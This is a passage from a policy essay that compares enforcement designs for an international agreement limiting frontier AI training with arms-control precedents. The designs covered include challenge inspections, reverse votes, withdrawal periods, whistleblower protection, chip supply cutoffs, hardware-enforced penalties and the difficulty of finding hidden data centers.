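*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has much of the same text but a different council. Its 15 members are the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten that the parties elect. A majority can approve a challenge inspection. In the example, Japan would need eight votes, and China, with one vote, could not block the inspection alone.

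| Text | Who votes | What the vote must achieve | Can the accused stop an inspection alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 members, without the accuser or the accused | 31 votes to stop it | No |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first | Agreement of all members to start it | Yes, if it is on the Council |
| If Anyone Builds It | 15 members | 8 votes to start it | No |

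The website's version would make inspections much easier to approve, but it would probably be harder to negotiate. Eight governments could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data center even if both countries objected. Hovi and Skodvin expected the United States to accept enforcement that constrains others more than itself, and there is little reason to think China is different. Both would probably insist on a veto, as the great powers did at San Francisco in 1945.

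A majority can also be hard to find. In the EU, a proposal to suspend trade terms with Israel did not need unanimity but still lacked the votes. Governments that buy their AI services and chips from the United States or China would have similar reasons to abstain, and an abstention would count against the inspection because approval requires a majority of the whole council.

### Force as the next step

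Article XII is the main enforcement route when the suspect is a Council member, because the Council can block everything else. It lets any party act on "credible evidence" that a state, inside or outside the agreement, is working toward superintelligence in violation of its rules. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the acting party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the target's government. The other parties agree not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate against it.

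The Council reviews each action afterward. But if the United States attacked a Chinese data center, a finding against it would presumably need an American vote, so the veto that protects a suspected violator would also protect a government that attacked on weak evidence.

Scher and colleagues explain that most treaties leave such threats unspoken. They made theirs explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and because writing the power down allowed them to limit it. The text probably could not make every such attack legal. The draft invokes the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers reject the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so the agreement could not take away the protection against attack of a country that has not joined.

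The precedents they cite are discouraging. These include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. The strikes on Iran did serious damage, but the IAEA has since been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data center might similarly end inspections of every other data center in the country.

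None of those targets had nuclear weapons either, but the United States and China do. A military strike by one on the other would risk nuclear war, so the threat is least believable against the two states that can block an inspection. Cyberattacks and sabotage are more plausible, though each country would expect the other to retaliate in kind.

Scher and colleagues could reply that their agreement would exist only if both governments saw superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival. Each would then have little to gain from cheating and strong reasons to let inspectors clear up a suspicion, and might also risk more to stop a violator. The draft works best if those beliefs last, but a new leader may not share them. The United States agreed to the Iran deal in 2015 and withdrew in 2018 under a different president.

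### Leaving the agreement

The draft has no end date, but a party can leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, a common phrase in arms control treaties. During the 12 months' notice, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They also acknowledge that barriers to exit may fail, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

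Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months for withdrawal. If a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and begins to build a data center for them, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a leading data center at the time had taken about four months, so Finke set the notice period to match. This is short but not unusual. In a sample of 86 international agreements, a little over a quarter had shorter notice periods.

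The two notice periods serve different purposes. Finke wants members to feel able to leave lawfully, because governments are likely to change their minds about AI quickly, and a government that feels trapped may cheat. Scher and colleagues worry more that one departure would start a race the others have to join. Four months would leave little time to dismantle a country's chip clusters, but a government that left in order to compete would be unlikely to want to dismantle them anyway.

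Finke also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that, if members cannot switch off each other's chips, few material penalties would bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation matters most to a country that expects to keep gaining from trade with the others, and Finke is unsure whether trade between states with and without advanced AI would continue to bring such gains.

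Finke assumes, without testing it, that reputation is important. The assumption is consistent with Russia's choice to accept expulsion from the Council of Europe rather than end its invasion. If the assumption is right, the inspection rule in Scher and colleagues' draft matters even more, because a government loses its reputation only if others believe it cheated. A member of the draft's Council could veto the inspection that would produce the best evidence. Its rival would then have to persuade other governments with its own intelligence, which they might doubt because it came from a competitor.

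## Which designs the record supports for an AI agreement

When a government accuses a rival based on its own spying, others may doubt it, so an AI agreement would work better if it depended less on such claims. Past agreements and recent proposals offer seven designs that could help, each aimed at a different obstacle.

| Design | Closest precedent | Main obstacle it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections | IAEA visits to declared nuclear sites | The stigma of a special request |
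| Automatic triggers | The CITES penalty for missing trade reports | The need for an accuser |
| Reverse votes | Snapback, challenge inspections | Vetoes by the accused and its friends |
| Accusers other than governments | ILO delegates | The accuser's diplomatic and trade losses |
| Small early penalties | The EU's budget rule | Reluctance to use a severe clause |
| Benefits that lapse | The UN vote lost over unpaid dues | The need for other governments to carry out a penalty |
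| Penalties built into chips | None, though snapback comes nearest | Every human decision after detection |

### Routine inspections

Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The checks went on whether or not anyone suspected a violation, so neither government had to accuse the other to get an inspection.

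In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analyzed 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. Treaties between two countries used those countries' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, 47 percent of the arrangements used an organization's inspectors. Organizations also used cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

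The record supports routine inspection better than any other design. The IAEA regularly visits unexpected places where governments have accepted such visits as routine, but it almost never requests special inspections. The same approach would suit large data centers. Scher and colleagues' draft would keep inspectors in them continuously at first. They note in their commentary that American regulators already station two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

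However, routine visits reach only the places a state has declared, and they can stop when relations worsen. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia halted inspections under New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022. Russia suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

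Staffing would also be harder than in nuclear or chemical inspection. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors' task would be less clear because, unlike sarin, which has no civilian use, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding the chips would therefore reveal little about whether anyone was breaking the agreement.

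### Automatic triggers from computing data

In June 2026 Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a new organization that would inspect automatically whenever its monitoring data showed an anomaly. The data would cover electricity use, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with whatever companies volunteered. The researchers argued that verification cannot depend on a state's willingness to accuse, because governments do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron.

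The Syrian case fits that argument, since Russia protected Syria. But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, whether or not the country to be inspected had a patron, so the record cannot show that patrons are the main reason for the lack of requests. The proposal would help either way, because no country would have to make an accusation.

False alarms are a serious problem if violations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors monitor 1,000 large electricity users, two of which hide a banned training run. Their system catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. It would raise about 52 alarms, and only about one in 29 would be real. If the system required a second, independent signal with the same error rates, about 39 percent of alarms would be real, but it would catch only 81 percent of violators.

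An alarm like this can justify a visit but not a penalty. A violator would also try to avoid setting it off, for instance by splitting a training run among several sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues left calibrating the triggers to later work. Governments would probably fight hard over the calibration, since each would want thresholds that its own facilities stay below.

The CITES rule on missing trade reports suggests a trigger that is harder to manipulate. An AI agreement could treat a data center's failure to send its monitoring data as a violation in itself. That violation should lead to an inspection without a committee vote. When breeding data raised suspicions about Cambodia's monkey trade, the decision went to a committee that included the buying countries, and it declined to act.

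### Reverse votes

A reverse vote brought UN sanctions back on Iran in 2025 against the wishes of Russia and China, which then refused to apply them. An inspection needs much less help from other governments than sanctions do, so the reverse vote suits inspections better.

With this change, an inspection under Scher and colleagues' draft would go ahead unless both members of the Council, the United States and China, opposed it. Either could therefore send inspectors to the other at will, up to the draft's limit of 20 visits a year in one country. An accused government could still refuse to let inspectors in, but it would break the agreement by doing so. Under the present draft, it could block the inspection by voting no.

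Each government would fear that the other would use inspections to steal secrets, or request inspections out of spite. Something like the chemical weapons treaty's managed access might ease the fear of theft in a data center, where inspectors could measure electricity, heat and network traffic without reading any code. But these measurements may not reveal exactly what the chips are computing.

Still, the unused challenge inspection is a warning against expecting too much from the voting rule alone.

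### Accusers other than governments

Individuals exposed some of the worst violations of weapons treaties. Wasil and colleagues recount that defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program and an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the IAEA's inspectors had not found Iran's program.

AI development may be unusually open to exposure by whistleblowers because it depends on a small number of specialists. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Their draft agreement would offer whistleblowers asylum and make contracts unenforceable if they forbid reporting a violation.

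Whistleblower protection would help most in countries where people can already speak fairly freely. Belarus imprisoned a union leader who sat on the ILO's own Governing Body, and an engineer on a secret military project in an authoritarian state would risk at least as much. An agreement that relied on whistleblowers would therefore probably expose American violations more often than Chinese ones, and the American government might resent that.

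Companies could also be required to report violations. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, pointed out that a company renting out computing power, or the government of the country where the chips are, should notice a violation sooner than international inspectors would. A duty to report would also help settle who is to blame, which may otherwise be unclear because the culprit could be the company that owns the chips, the customer who rented them or a government behind either.

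An organization's own officials are a weaker choice for starting enforcement than they seem. Unlike member states, they have no trade to lose, but they depend on members for money and access. The IAEA's Director General could have requested a special inspection in Syria but did not, and WHO publicly criticized Tanzania more readily than China. Officials are more likely to act if the rules require them to, as when UN staff must list the countries that are behind on their dues.

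### Small penalties before large ones

Inspectors will often find something odd that doesn't prove a violation. Baker and colleagues set out responses to such cases, each more burdensome than the one before. The inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate one question closely, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, require a temporary pause in the use of some chips, or impose partial penalties.

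Mild measures are easier to agree on and do less damage if imposed by mistake. The EU withheld money from Hungary but never voted to suspend its rights, and the World Bank halted its programs in Russia without using its suspension clause. Using mild measures first would also separate governments that broke a rule by accident, or for lack of skilled staff, from those that meant to cheat.

A violator could use each step to gain time. The ILO reviewed Belarus's conduct every year for almost 19 years before it invoked Article 33. An AI agreement would have far less time. On the hidden cluster in the earlier example, a training run 100 times larger than Scher and colleagues' limit would take about 231 days. If each of Baker and colleagues' five steps took 30 days, the procedure would take 150 days, so it would finish before the run did only if someone noticed the run within its first 81 days.

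The steps therefore need short deadlines, and each should lead automatically to the next unless members vote to stop it. The temporary pause should also come early, because it halts any violation while the investigation continues. If the investigation found no violation at the data center, the government would have lost some computing time, and the agreement could provide compensation for it.

### Benefits that lapse

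A benefit is easier to take away when it has to be renewed, because it expires if the government providing it does nothing. Wasil and colleagues found that arms control organizations already attract members with benefits, such as the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear energy. Those benefits are small compared with access to AI chips.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could buy chips from each other, while exporters would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors could not verify what members' chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

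A threat to cut off chip supplies is credible because so few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A handful of governments could therefore cut off a violator, much as importing countries do under CITES.

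The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, so the threat of cutting off new chips is strong against importers, moderate against China, which is building its own chip industry, and weak against the United States. China would have good reason to reject a penalty that could hardly affect the United States. A cutoff would also work slowly, because a violator could keep using its existing chips for several years.

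An idea in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) might make the threat more even. The paper is about how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

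Patell and Guest acknowledged that the right amount would be hard to set. A loss that seems large today might look trivial to a country that expected powerful AI to make it vastly richer, and such a country might be able to take the chips back by force. They thought the United States was very unlikely to accept anything like this at present.

### Penalties built into the chips

The most radical proposals would let hardware carry out the penalty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests revoking the digital licenses that chips would need to run, or having chips deactivate themselves when they pass a limit on computation. Finke describes other proposals that would give each member a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any member could stop the others' work by withholding its key.

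*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also describes a more modest use of the same technology, in which chips only prove to other governments that their owners are following the rules. If the proof failed, governments would choose their own responses, probably by ceasing to verify and comply themselves. This leaves enforcement, the hardest step, to governments, but it does not require any of them to let a machine switch off its data centers.

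Patell and Guest took the automatic version furthest. Their scheme would lock or degrade important American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if sensors detected that the United States had launched a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centers. They compared the scheme to snapback because both impose a punishment unless somebody intervenes.

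Under snapback, the Security Council had 30 days in which it could have stopped the sanctions, though that would have taken nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. A hardware penalty might lack such a check. Adding one might let a powerful violator block the penalty, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous. A rival might even fake evidence of a violation to shut down its opponent's data centers. Patell and Guest suggested that a lock could expire after a set time, which would limit the damage from an error.

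The technology is also immature. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that suitable chips might take several years to develop, and Scher and colleagues believe that current security flaws would let owners bypass remote controls. A government could also build new systems without the device. This design has the least support from experience of the seven, because governments have never accepted a severe penalty that no one could stop. The version with the best chance is a chip license that expires after a few months unless inspectors renew it, which is another form of the lapsing benefit.

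### Two states, private companies and hidden chips

Unlike most of these precedents, an AI agreement would have two members that matter far more than the rest. This makes some problems easier. Each would be the main victim of the other's cheating, so neither could leave the accusation to somebody else. Each could also punish the other by resuming the AI work it had stopped. But that would end the agreement, as the collapse of New START shows, so the penalty is of little use against a small violation.

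Most of the evidence would belong to private companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to internal information when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

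METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions. That may satisfy readers who trust METR, but Beijing would hardly accept a summary of evidence that an American company had withheld. The United States has also sided with companies before. According to Wasil and colleagues, it rejected a plan to verify compliance with the biological weapons treaty partly because of concerns about proprietary information.

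The most difficult difference to deal with may be that a violation can be very hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten divided verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They concluded that as violations came to require less computing power, finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail.

They based this on what a data center looks like from outside:

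| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | What an observer could see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size, and a steady load of about 10 megawatts |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled equipment like that on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated satellite search that found all the data centers in its sample above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones. They thought that if the owner was actively hiding the chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them could not be ruled out. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that more work would leave about a million unaccounted for, and 10,000 chips would be only 1 percent of those. But the 10,000-chip boundary comes from one public study, and intelligence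 agencies may do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten left open what should happen after a violation comes to light. But a violation has to be found before anyone can respond to it, and that affects the choice of design. Reverse votes, lapsing benefits and hardware penalties all act on violations already found or chips already monitored. Only whistleblowers, spying and strict tracking of new chips help much against secret sites, and tracking works best if it starts before many more chips go missing.

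### How fast an agreement would have to act

AI also changes much faster than the technologies that earlier treaties cover. A common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

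The table shows how much time horizons would grow during several procedures if that pace continued.

| Procedure | Duration | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint against Myanmar to the Article 33 resolution | 4 years | About 10,000-fold |
| Notice of withdrawal in Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | About 10-fold |
| Notice of withdrawal that Finke recommends | 4 months | About 2.2-fold |
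| Snapback, from notification to sanctions | 30 days | 21 percent |
| Access for a challenge inspection in Scher and colleagues' draft | 24 hours | 0.6 percent |

The first figure is an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last four years. An agreement that limited training should also slow the trend. But Finke points out that a cap on computing power alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms and data would keep improving models. Members would therefore have to revise the limits often, or a training run of a size that was harmless when they signed could become dangerous while remaining legal.

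The formal deadlines in the newer procedures are short enough, and most of the delay comes before they start. The three European governments began the 30-day snapback procedure four and a half years after Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments. The 24-hour deadline in Scher and colleagues' draft begins only after the United States and China have agreed to inspect. Cutting that deadline to 12 hours would save only 12 hours, while an automatic trigger could save months or years.

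### What governments will sign

Designs that remove a government's power to block enforcement also give it a reason not to join. Finke discusses a council of experts that would decide when AI development could safely resume. Governments might disagree with the experts, and would be less likely to join if they could not overrule them.

According to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions began with a group of governments frustrated by talks in which any state could block progress. They started a separate process with a shared goal, a two-year deadline and voting in place of the veto. The treaty was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China. Wan and colleagues argue that it has still damaged the reputations of countries that use the weapons, and they recommend the same approach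 for autonomous weapons.

The approach would be less useful for limits on the most advanced AI. A ban on cluster munitions saves lives wherever its members fight, even if other armies keep the weapons. But a limit on training that excluded the United States or China would let one of the two leading developers continue, and the other would then have little reason to hold back.

Whether states accept inspection also depends on timing. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements they studied, dating from 1817 to 2021, have no oversight. They think rival states accept inspection when they trust each other enough to negotiate but fear undetected cheating. Finke similarly expects governments to worry less about sovereignty if they believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war.

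The United States, Russia and China have accepted some clauses whose use they could not block. Russia and China agreed to snapback, but it was aimed at Iran. The United States accepted reverse votes at the World Trade Organization and later disabled the appeals system by blocking appointments. The most encouraging case is the chemical weapons treaty, which all three joined even though none of them can veto an inspection on its own soil. They kept the right to limit what inspectors see, and any of them could still veto binding UN sanctions in the Security Council. An AI agreement may get no more than this from Washington and Beijing, which would accept inspections they could not veto but keep their veto over any binding sanctions that follow.
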